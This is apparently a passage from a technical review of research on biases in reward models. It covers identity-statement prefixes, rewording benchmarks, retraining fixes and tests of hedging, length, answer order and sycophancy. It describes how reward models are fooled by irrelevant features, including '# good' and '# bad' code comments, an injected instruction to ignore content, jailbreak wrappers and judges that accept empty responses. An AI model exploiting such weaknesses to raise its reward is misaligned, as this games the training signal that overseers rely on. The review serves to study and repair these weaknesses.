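Razin and colleagues tested only the simplest generative design, in which the model answers immediately. According to *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), research on generative reward models has moved towards increasingly long written reasoning before the verdict. When a model reasons first, its final hidden state also reflects the text it has written, and the analysis of a single training step no longer describes the whole process. The simpler design is still relevant, since *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) trains a judge without written reasoning and uses its confidence in its verdict as the reward for reinforcement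 learning. Researchers have also found that judges of this kind accept some responses with no content, a failure that a test on ordinary preference pairs would miss.

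## Identity statements added to responses, tested on seven base models

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, measured how a single added sentence affects reward models built on seven base models. They put a short statement, such as "I am a woman." or "I am black.", in front of a response and left the rest unchanged. Such a statement doesn't make legal advice any better or worse, so it wouldn't affect the scores of a reward model that evaluated only the content. The researchers use the term "prefix bias" for a systematic shift in preference caused by such a statement.

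### Both responses in one text

Most of the training data came from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which pairs comments on the same Reddit post and infers preferences from their scores, not from side-by-side comparisons. According to Stanford's page for the dataset, a comment counts as preferred if it was posted later than the other but has a higher score, even though the earlier comment had more time to collect votes. The part drawn from Reddit's legal-advice forum has about 21,000 training pairs.

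The reward models have a scalar head, but they don't score one response at a time. The input contains the prompt, one response labelled "Response1" and the other labelled "Response2", and the head returns a single number S for the whole text. The model reads each pair in both orders and prefers response a₁ to response a₂ if

S(prompt, a₁, a₂) > S(prompt, a₂, a₁)

Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the difference between these two numbers, so S comes to measure how much better the first response is than the second. According to Kumar and colleagues, this format agrees with human choices more often than scoring each response separately. With this format, the final hidden state also reflects both responses, so the effect of a phrase can depend on what the other response contains.

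### Win rates and accuracy

The researchers compute the win-rate deviation by adding different prefixes to two copies of the same response and having the model choose between them. The win rate is the share of responses for which the copy with the first prefix wins, and the deviation is the win rate minus 0.5. For Llama 2 7B trained on the legal-advice data, "I am a woman." against "I am a man." gives a deviation of 0.4046, so the copy with "woman" won 90.5% of the time. The copy with "woman" won 98.8% of the time against a copy with no prefix.

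This measure counts wins regardless of margin. A model that added a hundredth of a point to every response beginning "I am a woman." would have the maximum deviation of 0.5, but would rarely misrank two meaningfully different responses.

The accuracy deviation gives a better idea of the size of the effect. To calculate it, the researchers add one prefix to the response people preferred and another to the response they rejected, measure the model's accuracy, and subtract its accuracy without prefixes, which is 79.05% for Llama 2 7B.

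| Prefix on preferred response | Prefix on rejected response | Deviation (points) | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman | none | +8.95 | 88.0% |
| woman | man | +5.81 | 84.9% |
| man | none | +1.62 | 80.7% |
| none | man | −3.66 | 75.4% |
| man | woman | −9.16 | 69.9% |
| none | woman | −17.96 | 61.1% |

In the last row, only the rejected response has a prefix, and accuracy falls by almost 18 points. Putting the same prefix on both responses changes accuracy by less than half a point, so the extra words alone don't cause the drop.

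Even in the worst case, the model ranks 61% of pairs correctly, so the content still outweighs the prefix in most pairs. Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that the model relies disproportionately on the prefix rather than on the content is therefore too strong. The "woman" prefix wins nearly every comparison between otherwise identical responses because the prefix is the only difference between them.

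Among the race prefixes, "I am black." had the strongest effect. A copy of a response with this prefix scored higher than a copy with no prefix 99.4% of the time, one with "I am hispanic." 82% of the time, and one with "I am white." 79% of the time. Adding "I am black." to only the rejected response lowered accuracy by 15 points. But in the one-word test by Christian and colleagues, names of minority groups were among the lowest-scoring answers.

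### The seven models compared

Kumar and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each base model, then trained each reward model for one pass over the legal-advice data. The table gives the average size of the deviations, ignoring their signs.

| Base model | Accuracy without prefixes | Gender: win rate | Gender: accuracy (points) | Race: win rate | Race: accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
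| OPT-350M | 70.6% | 0.439 | 4.2 | 0.322 | 2.4 |
| Flan-T5-large | 79.5% | 0.479 | 11.0 | 0.484 | 12.3 |
| GPT-J 6B | 79.5% | 0.417 | 13.9 | 0.380 | 12.5 |
| Falcon 7B | 79.4% | 0.364 | 6.2 | 0.333 | 6.9 |
| Llama 7B | 79.1% | 0.454 | 9.6 | 0.409 | 11.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 79.1% | 0.441 | 5.3 | 0.366 | 5.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 81.9% | 0.374 | 5.8 | 0.335 | 7.7 |

Every model has a large win-rate deviation, which Kumar and colleagues take as a sign that the bias comes from the preference data rather than the base model. However, the model with the highest deviations, Flan-T5-large, also differs in design. It includes an encoder that reads text in both directions, while the other six models read only from left to right.

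The accuracy columns fit this conclusion less well. Kumar and colleagues attribute OPT's small deviations to its low accuracy, which had less room to fall. But the other six models start within three points of one another, and their average gender deviations range from 5.3 to 13.9 points. Llama 7B and Llama 2 7B have the same size and starting accuracy, yet the prefixes change Llama 7B's accuracy almost twice as much. Either the base model affects how strongly a reward model reacts, or the results vary considerably between training runs. It is hard to tell which, because the researchers give no figures for repeated runs.

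They also suggest that larger models resist the bias better, citing Llama 2 13B. Its win-rate deviations are lower than those of Llama 2 7B, but its accuracy deviations are slightly higher for both gender and race.

### The case for blaming the data

Changing the data gives better evidence than changing the base model. Kumar and colleagues trained reward models on data from three more Reddit forums, about human resources, academia and simple explanations. They dropped OPT from this analysis because of its low accuracy. In all four forums, the remaining models preferred "woman" to both "man" and no prefix. For race, they usually preferred "black", then "hispanic", then "white", then no prefix, though with more exceptions. The effects were smaller on the human-resources data, but even there Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell to 47%, below chance, when the preferred response had the "man" prefix and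 the rejected one had "woman".

The order changed when the researchers trained on HH-RLHF, a collection from Anthropic in which language models wrote the responses. All the models now ranked no prefix first, then "woman", then "man", with the last two sometimes level. For race, no prefix and "white" were roughly level, followed by "hispanic" and then "black". Prefixes still changed accuracy by around 10 points on average over the whole collection, but by much less on the harmlessness part. The base models, input format and head were unchanged, so the reversal must come from the data.

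The researchers also tested the base models before any preference training. They asked each one which response was better and compared the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. Each base model had its own pattern. For example, Flan-T5-large strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", and Falcon 7B had the opposite preference. After training on the Reddit data, the patterns were similar. However, training also changed how the preference was read out, from next-token probabilities to a new scalar head, which weakens the comparison.

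The convergence is compatible with *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, even though that paper found that differences between base models persisted after training on identical preference pairs. Shared data can give every reward model the same favourite prefix while the base model still influences how much the prefix affects the score. A measure that only counts wins would hide most of that influence.

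### Any prefix against none

The average win-rate deviations also mix two effects, a preference for one group over another and a preference for having a prefix at all. Two of the three gender comparisons and three of the six race comparisons are between a prefix and no prefix. The results below show the two effects separately for Llama 2 7B on the legal-advice data.

| Prefixes | Prefix against none | One group against another |
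|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.459 | 0.405 |
| Race | 0.449 | 0.282 |

Kumar and colleagues give exact figures for individual comparisons only for this model, but the averages limit what the figures for the others could be. Because no single deviation can exceed 0.5, Flan-T5-large's average of 0.479 over three gender comparisons means that its deviation between "woman" and "man" must be at least 0.43, a win rate of 93% or more. Falcon's average of 0.364 could arise if either prefix always beat no prefix and "woman" beat "man" only 59% of the time.

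The researchers didn't test a neutral sentence, such as "I am forty years old.", which would have shown whether any personal opening helps a response. Some preference data suggest that it might. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for features that distinguish preferred from rejected responses in seven preference datasets, controlling for length. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a representation of text into a few features that people can interpret. In the SHP data, offering anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance raised a response's win rate by 10 points, and slang raised it by 7. The annotators of HH-RLHF, however, disliked informality.

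"I am a man." reads like the start of an anecdote on Reddit, but in a chatbot's reply it is odd and false. That could explain, without any preference about gender or race, why a response with any identity statement beats one without after training on Reddit data, and loses to it after training on HH-RLHF. It can't explain why "woman" beats "man" nine times in ten on Llama 2 7B. It also isn't obvious that voters were favouring people like themselves, since Stanford notes that Reddit users are disproportionately male. Kumar and colleagues did not check how often such statements, or words like "woman", occur in the preferred comments, so the origin of this preference remains unknown.

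### Adding random prefixes to the training data

If the data cause the bias, changing the data should reduce it. For each training pair, Kumar and colleagues added three copies with randomly chosen prefixes on the two responses and kept the original label. In these copies, the prefix is a poor predictor of which response people preferred. A model that raises the score for "I am a woman." gets many of them wrong, so training pushes it to rely on something else. The method assumes that a prefix would not have changed which response voters preferred, which is reasonable for legal advice but might not hold for a question about pregnancy.

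Training Llama 2 7B with prefixes substantially reduced the accuracy deviations and hardly changed accuracy without prefixes. The benefit partly carried over to prefixes missing from training. Training with race prefixes made the model less sensitive to gender prefixes, and vice versa, though the reduction was smaller than when the model was trained on the matching set.

The win rates between groups fell close to one half, but the models now clearly preferred responses with no prefix to those with any prefix. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as a better ability to tell necessary from extraneous information. But random prefixes give a model a reason to ignore the sentence and no obvious reason to penalise it. The preference may be small and consistent, which would produce a high win rate and, as observed, little change in accuracy.

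Augmentation also requires a developer to know which sentences to add. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) instead builds fairness constraints into reward training, so that the model performs about equally well for different demographic groups. The developer then doesn't need a list of sentences, but still has to specify the groups.

### Other formats and newer models

All seven reward models read two responses together and use the same kind of head, so comparing them can't show whether either choice contributes to the bias. Reading responses in pairs may well matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, asked four Llama and Qwen chat models to judge responses, then rewrote the rejected responses to be more assertive, wordy or flattering. The judges' preferences flipped in about 35% of cases when they compared two responses side by side, but in only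 9% when they scored each response separately. These judges were prompted chat models without scalar heads, but the result suggests that scoring responses separately might have produced smaller prefix effects.

The base models are also old, none of them newer than 2023. *One Bias After Another* found that more recent reward models still react to irrelevant features of a response. At least one recent model reacts to identity statements too. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a Skywork reward model that is built on Qwen3 8B and scores one response at a time. They put the identity in the prompt and kept the response the same, using only requests for which race or gender should make no difference. The response scored higher under the "white" prompt than the "black" one in 69.0% of comparisons, and higher under the "male" prompt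 than the "female" one in 73.8%.

This is the opposite direction from the Reddit results, but the two tests measure different things. Part of the gap that Demir and colleagues found is a constant added to every response under one prompt. That constant has no effect when training compares only responses to the same prompt, but the rest of the gap does. Responses that a language model had written for a male user gained 0.379 points from the switch to the male prompt, while those written for a female user gained 0.088. Half the difference, about 0.15, is a bonus for matching the response to the user's stated gender. The corresponding bonus for race is 0.09.

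Unlike Kumar and colleagues, Demir and colleagues trained a policy. They started from a small Qwen model fine-tuned only on conversations that didn't mention people, and trained it with the Skywork scores. The policy's responses became more helpful, but they also diverged more between the two versions of a prompt. An added training term slowed this divergence but did not prevent it. The term scores both sets of responses under the same prompt, with the words for race or gender swapped to fit.

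## Rewording a response while keeping its meaning

If a reward model's scores depend on meaning, rewording two responses should not change which one it ranks higher. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested this on leading reward models by altering RewardBench items in 28 ways. Many of these changes affect the whole text, often including the prompt, whereas Kumar and colleagues had added one sentence at a time to a response.

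### How the items change

In one example, the prompt is "Name two animal species that live in the ocean," and people preferred the answer that names two animals to the one that names three.

| Version | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Dolphin and shark. | Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins. |
| Paraphrase | Shark and dolphin. | The ocean is home to a variety of creatures … (then the same three animals) |
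| Typing errors | Dolphin anw shark. | Common pcean animals include syarks, whales, and dolphins. |
| Speech and back | Dolphin in Shark. | Common ocean animals include sharps, whales and dolphins. |

Wu and colleagues class these three changes as naturalistic because they imitate noise a reward model might encounter in use. A language model writes the paraphrases, and speech software reads the text aloud and transcribes it. Controlled transformations follow fixed templates. One puts ten quotation marks on each side of the text, and another quotes the preferred response before the prompt and adds an instruction to ignore it. The remaining transformations target code, mathematics or safety, for example by wrapping a harmful request in a known jailbreak (a prompt designed to make a chatbot ignore its safety training).

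Few of these changes leave quality exactly the same, so Wu and colleagues look mainly at rankings instead of scores. Quotation marks, for example, make both responses look worse, so the preferred one should still rank higher. They measure the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

### How far accuracy falls

The tests covered seven explicit reward models and three generative ones, all near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. Six of the seven explicit models each have the same developer, base model and size as a model in the token search by Christian and colleagues.

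Paraphrasing lowers the accuracy of Skywork's Llama-based explicit model from 91% to 75% and of its Gemma-based explicit model from 83% to 68%. The table shows the accuracy points lost under some of the other changes, as simple averages for each kind of model and separately for two Skywork models built on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Change | Explicit (7 models) | Generative (3 models) | Skywork explicit | Skywork generative |
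|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors (neighbouring keys) | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Preferred response quoted before the prompt | 20 | 11 | 9 | 13 |
| Prompt in a letter-shift cipher (Rot-13) | 27 | 12 | 25 | 14 |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 10 | 12 | 23 | 15 |
| Misleading comments in code | 61 | 56 | 71 | 76 |
| Other response's code appended | 55 | 34 | 78 | 35 |
| Third jailbreak prompt | 16 | 28 | 4 | 1 |

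The misleading comments come closest to single-word triggers. Wu and colleagues wrote "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the faulty one. Comments don't affect what a program does, but the accuracy of Skywork's explicit model fell from 93% to 22%. Accuracy stayed at 93% when every line of both programs was followed by "# bad", so the clutter alone didn't cause the fall. Whether this is a fault is debatable, because a user has some reason to distrust an answer with every line marked as bad.

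The mathematics result is harder to justify. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading, so a reward model could rank them correctly by recognising the layout. When the researchers swapped the layouts, scores fell for correct solutions and rose for wrong ones, and the accuracy of Skywork's explicit model fell from 95% to 73%. The model still ranked most pairs correctly, so it wasn't relying on layout alone.

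Wu and colleagues conclude that explicit and generative models are similarly brittle. The generative models lose less accuracy in five of the seven rows, but two of them have 70 billion parameters, while the largest explicit model has 27 billion. The two Skywork models make a fairer comparison. The generative one is much more robust to the cipher and the appended code, and about as robust or slightly less so to most other changes. These two models also differ in more than the type of score, because the generative model reads both responses together and the explicit one scores them separately. The generative advantage isn't dependable either, since a 70-billion-parameter generative model from Meta fell from 91% to 8% under one jailbreak prompt and to 12% under another. The benchmark included no implicit reward models, which Razin and colleagues had found to be poor at ranking paraphrases because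 every token adds its own term to the score.

Models trained specifically to give rewards may be less sensitive to rewording than general-purpose models. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested both kinds on judging a robot's behaviour from images and a written instruction. The dedicated reward models changed their judgements less when the instruction was reworded. The paper also found that a model can be accurate on average and still change its verdict when the wording changes.

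Skywork's Llama-based and Gemma-based explicit models learned from the same preference pairs but have different weaknesses. Typing errors lower the Llama-based model's performance by 4 points and the Gemma-based model's by 17, while appended code lowers their performance by 78 and 31 points, respectively. The models also differ in size and learning rate, which may contribute to these differences.

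Some of the starting accuracies are suspicious, too. Skywork's Gemma-based model ranks above its Llama-based one on the RewardBench leaderboard, but in these tests it starts at 79% on the full set of items, while the Llama-based one starts at 91%. A Llama-based model from nicolinho starts at 70% on Python code and rises to 91% when "# bad" follows every line of both programs, though there is no obvious reason for such comments to help. The chat template or the numerical precision may not have suited Skywork's Gemma-based model and nicolinho's model, in which case their results are weak evidence about the effects of rewording.

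### Training paraphrases to score alike

As a repair, Wu and colleagues add a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. They start from human ratings instead of preference pairs. If s is the rating of response y, and ỹ is a paraphrase of y, the loss for one example is

L = (r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term pulls the score towards the rating, and the second pulls the two scores together. Suppose people rated a response 3, and the model gives it 3.2 and its paraphrase 2.7. The first term is 0.04. With α at 10, the value the researchers chose, the second is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, so the gap between the two scores accounts for nearly all of the loss. Without the first term, a model could reach zero loss by giving every response the same score.

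A simpler method treats the paraphrase as another training example with the same rating. In this example its loss would be 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, which does much less to push the two scores together. The researchers trained both versions and a standard model on the HelpSteer2 ratings, starting from a Llama 3 chat model, and used Llama 3 70B to write the paraphrases. Each cell below gives accuracy on the original items, then on the altered ones.

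| Category | Standard | Paraphrases as extra data | Paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The penalty produces the smallest drop in every category. On Chat Hard, which contains conversations with subtle differences in quality, it cuts the drop from 16.6 points to 8.7, but slightly more than half of that improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original items. On Safety, the model with the penalty is less accurate than the standard one on both original and altered items. Wu and colleagues consider accuracy on altered items the better guide to quality, because models may have overfitted to RewardBench. Overfitting is a reasonable concern for leaderboard models, but a loss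 of 2 to 6 points on ordinary items matters because most text that a reward model scores in practice contains no ciphers or stray quotation marks.

The benefit extends well beyond paraphrases. On Chat Hard, the drop under paraphrasing barely changes, from 6.6 points to 6.4, while the average drop under the other transformations falls from 17.1 to 8.9. This helps developers who can't anticipate every kind of noise, but it is odd if the penalty works by teaching the model what a paraphrase is. The penalty may instead make the scores less responsive to small changes of any kind, which would also explain the lower accuracy on the original items.

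Wu and colleagues then used the reward models to improve a language model's outputs. In one test, the language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt and the reward model picked the best. In another, the researchers fine-tuned the language model on responses picked this way. Llama 3 70B, acting as judge, rated outputs obtained with the penalised reward model above those obtained with the standard one in up to 59% of comparisons. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the win rates were 58% and 57% for picking the best response and 52% after fine-tuning. These samples contained only 100 to 250 pairs, so the 52% is compatible with no benefit. Llama 3 70B had also written the training paraphrases, and it may be biased towards text like its own.

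### When a paraphrase changes quality

The main objection to these experiments is that an automatic paraphrase may change how good a response is. In one clear case from the table of examples, speech software turned a response into "Dolphin in Shark.", which no longer names two animals properly, so a reward model that stops preferring it hasn't necessarily made a mistake. A paraphraser could also remove the flaw that made people reject a weak response. The risk is greatest for pairs of responses that were already close in quality.

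Wu and colleagues instructed the paraphraser to keep the style and leave the meaning completely unchanged. For back-translation, back-transcription and word deletion, they rejected any version that a separate language model scored below 0.7 for similarity to the original. They also checked a few outputs by hand, and they acknowledge that none of these steps guarantees equivalence. The similarity threshold is a weak safeguard, since "Dolphin in Shark." evidently passed it. The researchers relied on the original labels, but asking people to rank a sample of the paraphrased pairs again would show how much of the drop is due to the reward models.

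The objection is stronger against the training penalty than against the benchmark. A few bad paraphrases add noise to a test, but the penalty trains the model to give every paraphrase the same score as the original. If paraphrases are often a little worse, the model becomes less sensitive to real differences in quality.

### Pairs with an unrelated question

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, make the same criticism of paraphrases and propose different training data. Their method, CROME, adds two kinds of pair to a preference dataset. The first kind trains the reward model to respond to qualities that matter. A language model names five such qualities for a response, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites the response to be better or worse in one of them. The better version gets the "preferred" label.

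The other kind teaches it what to ignore. The researchers take two responses to one prompt and put them under an unrelated question. Neither now answers the question, so they label the pair a tie. If d is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

L = −½ [ ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d) ]

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. An off-topic response gets no credit for being longer or more polished. The method needs no paraphrase here, but it assumes that all irrelevant responses are equally bad, and a user might still prefer a polite one to a rude one.

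Srivastava and colleagues trained two types of reward model on the UltraFeedback preferences. The Bradley–Terry type scores each response separately, while the pairwise type takes both together and predicts which is preferred, "A" or "B". The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench. RRM is an earlier method that also adds responses from other prompts.

| Base model | Type | Standard | RRM | CROME |
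|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Bradley–Terry | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | pairwise | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Bradley–Terry | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | pairwise | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Bradley–Terry | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | pairwise | 53.8 | 66.2 | 70.7 |

CROME has the best average in every row, and much of its lead over RRM comes from the safety category. On Chat Hard, it does worse than RRM in three of the six rows. Whether pairwise models do better than the other type depends mostly on the base model. On the two larger bases, they do better in every comparison except RRM on Gemma 2 9B. They do worse in all three comparisons on Gemma 2 2B, where standard pairwise training scores barely above chance.

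On altered items, CROME raised the accuracy of the pairwise Gemma 2 9B model from 60.0% to 72.7% and that of the Bradley–Terry version from 61.5% to 69.8%. Both gains were larger than those on the original items. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark because Wu and colleagues had not released their data, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, accuracy fell by about half a point, so a developer who checked only those pairs would have seen no reason to use the method.

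CROME still depends on automatic rewriting for the pairs that differ in quality. When the researchers used Gemma 3 27B instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash to write these pairs, the pairwise model's score on altered items fell from 72.7% to 67.9%. Every kind of tie they tested, including paraphrases, gave better results than training without ties. Ties that used unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, while ties made by rewriting the rejected response to match the content of the preferred one worked best on altered items. Imperfect rewrites can therefore be useful for training, even though they are hard to use as evidence about a model's faults.

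### Testing explanations with edits

A benchmark of rewordings can show that a score is unstable without showing which features of the text caused the change. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose reasons for a reward model's preference, then tests each reason with counterfactual edits, versions of a response that differ in one respect. For example, if the proposed reason is that the higher-scoring response cites its source, a rewriting model removes that citation and adds one to the lower-scoring response. The reason passes if the score falls after the removal and rises after the addition.

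One question in their tests asks what people use for entertainment, according to a given statement. The lower-scoring answer is "FM system". Changing it to "According to the statement, FM systems." raises its score from −1.820 to −0.621. This change also makes "system" plural, so removing the opening phrase from the higher-scoring answer better isolates the phrase's effect. That removal lowers the score from 2.266 to 0.863. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this difference means the phrase multiplies the answer's odds of being preferred by about four, although it adds no information for the user.

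A reason that passes the test is not necessarily a bias. For example, another prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring answer is unclear about whether they can. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly." at the start raises its score from 0.297 to 3.031, which is appropriate because the added sentence makes the answer clear and correct on this point.

He and colleagues first trained the explainer on reasons written by GPT-4o, then used DPO to favour reasons that passed both edits over those that did not. On new response pairs scored by three explicit reward models, the best explainers produced reasons that passed both edits 41% to 48% of the time, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o. The test counts any change in the right direction, however small. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of reasons would pass by chance, so a single pass is modest evidence.

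To find biases, the researchers kept reasons that passed both edits on pairs where the reward model disagreed with people. For a reward model built on Mistral 7B, they grouped these into six habits:

- padding
- polished or technical language
- repeating the user's own details
- adding neighbouring topics
- decisive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

The list comes from only 50 response pairs, and another language model did the grouping, so it is more useful for finding biases to investigate than for measuring how common each one is.

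The repair uses GPT-4o to rewrite each rejected response so that it includes one of these habits. A second GPT-4o call checks that the preferred response is still better and lacks the habit. This avoids part of the objection to paraphrases, because the rewritten response only has to remain worse than the preferred one, not exactly as good as the original. He and colleagues then fine-tuned each reward model on 528 to 811 such pairs, mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs. As a control, they fine-tuned on the same total number of ordinary pairs. Other methods correct the score inside the model instead.

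| Reward model's base | Test of bias | Original | Ordinary pairs | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3 | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| Mistral 7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Mistral 7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

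The control, which uses only ordinary pairs, accounts for more than half of every model's improvement on RewardHackBench. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs add 4 to 5 points beyond the control for the Llama and Mistral models. The Qwen-based model, a newer one from Skywork, gains at most 0.4 points over the control on either test, which could easily be noise. It started with higher scores and had the fewest targeted pairs, so the small gain doesn't show that its base model makes biases harder to remove. General judging ability, measured on a separate benchmark, changed by less than 2 points for all three models.

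## Hedging, length and writing style in five newer reward models

A developer can also correct a finished reward model without retraining it by editing the hidden state just before the head turns it into a score. A Stanford team tried this in *One Bias After Another* after measuring how five reward models react to hedging, stated confidence, length, answer order, the user's opinion and the writing style of particular language models.

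Three of the five models come from Skywork's second generation. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that they were trained on 26 million curated preference pairs and claims that the series resists style biases. The three share a training pipeline but start from different base models, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of the base model. The fourth model, from Ai2, starts from Llama 3.1 8B, like one of the Skywork models, but was trained on a different set of about 350,000 pairs. Differences between these two models are therefore more likely to come from training than from the base model. The fifth is a 2023 model from the OpenAssistant project, built on the older DeBERTa.

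| Reward model | Base model | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | Qwen3 8B | 85.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | Qwen3 0.6B | 69.8% |
| Ai2 Llama 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | DeBERTa v3 large | 26.4% |

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents the benchmark in the last column. A reward model must give its highest score to the one correct response out of four, so guessing yields 25%, and the DeBERTa model does barely better.

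### An opening hedge

Most of the tests use questions with known answers, about 27,000 in all, from four benchmarks of arithmetic, general knowledge and reasoning. To test hedging, the researchers compared "The answer is X." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X."

A reward model can reasonably score a correct answer lower for hedging, since the user is better off without the doubt. The researchers propose ranking plain correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers and plain wrong answers. A reward model goes wrong when hedging makes it score a correct answer below a plainly stated wrong one, or when it lowers the score of an answer that deserved some doubt.

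| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Hedged correct beats plain wrong | Hedged wrong beats plain wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 | 46% | 5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 53% | 13% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | 28% | 5% |
| Ai2 Llama 8B | 22.6 | 52% | 26% |
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 40% | 34% |

These are simple averages over the four benchmarks. The five models lose an average of 22.6 points, and the average would be larger without DeBERTa, whose accuracy was already low. Three of the models score below chance when the hedge is added to the correct answer. On arithmetic, Skywork's Llama model, which was then first on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, ranks the hedged correct answer above the unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

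A reward model should score a wrong answer higher when it is hedged than when it is stated directly. The researchers write that all the models do the opposite, which is true of the averages. The one exception in the detailed results is Ai2's model, which prefers the hedged version 63% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong answers.

All three Skywork models have a large penalty, so changing the base model doesn't remove it. The two Qwen-based models differ by 7.5 points, while the two eight-billion-parameter Skywork models differ by 4, which suggests that size matters at least as much as family. The test has no neutral opening of similar length, such as "Having read the question, I think the answer is X," so some of the loss may be a reaction to any words that delay the answer.

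### Confidence labels

Next, the researchers added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to the correct answer and noted which version scored highest. They also recorded whether the reward model had ranked the correct answer first without any label. A well-calibrated reward model would favour "high" on the questions it gets right and "low" on the others. They measured calibration with Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

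The two Llama-based models had the highest correlations, 0.350 for Skywork's and 0.271 for Ai2's. Skywork's larger Qwen model reached 0.182, its smaller one 0.068, and DeBERTa 0.001. The two Llama-based models were trained differently, so their higher correlations may be an effect of the base model. But Skywork's larger Qwen model had done better with the hedge than its Llama model, so neither family handles expressions of doubt better in general.

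### Correct answers made longer

To test the effect of length, the researchers used arithmetic word problems, because a solution can be short or long and still be right. Llama 3.1 8B attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers sampled one correct and one incorrect attempt, which averaged 171 and 184 words. Llama then rewrote the correct solution to be longer, with an average of 477 words. Each reward model had to rank each version of the correct solution above the incorrect one.

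| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct solution | Accuracy, verbose correct solution | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Ai2 Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |

DeBERTa can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they are about equally long, and mostly picks the longer one when they aren't. This is the length bias that researchers have long complained about. The four newer models have the opposite problem. The Stanford team attributes it to overcorrection, since the developers of these models curated their training data to discourage rewarding verbosity. Nobody tested this by retraining a model on uncurated data, but comparisons between the models fit the explanation and suggest that training matters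 more here than the base model. The two Qwen-based models are within about two points of each other despite a thirteenfold difference in size, while the largest gap among the newer models is between Skywork's and Ai2's, which are both built on Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers don't describe checking that every step was still correct after the rewriting. A small language model that nearly triples a solution's length may well add mistakes, and a reward model should give solutions with mistakes lower scores.

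The newer models penalize padded arithmetic, and possibly other padded text, but not length in general. On RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of request, their scores rise with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Longer responses there may be better.

### Answer order and the user's opinion

In another test, the prompt lists four possible answers in a sentence, with the correct one either first or last. The order shouldn't matter, but on arithmetic it changes the accuracy of Skywork's Llama model by 24.3 points and that of Ai2's by 18.2. Skywork's Qwen models change by only 7.5 and 4.4 points. The difference between Llama and Qwen depends on the task. On the reasoning tasks from BigBench, the order has no effect on the accuracy of Skywork's Llama model but changes that of its small Qwen model by 21.1 points. Overall, DeBERTa favours the last option and the newer models favour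 the first.

To test sycophancy, the researchers added "I think the answer is X" to the user's question. They kept only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without this sentence, so that following a wrong suggestion was clearly an error.

| Reward model | Follows a wrong suggestion | Follows a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
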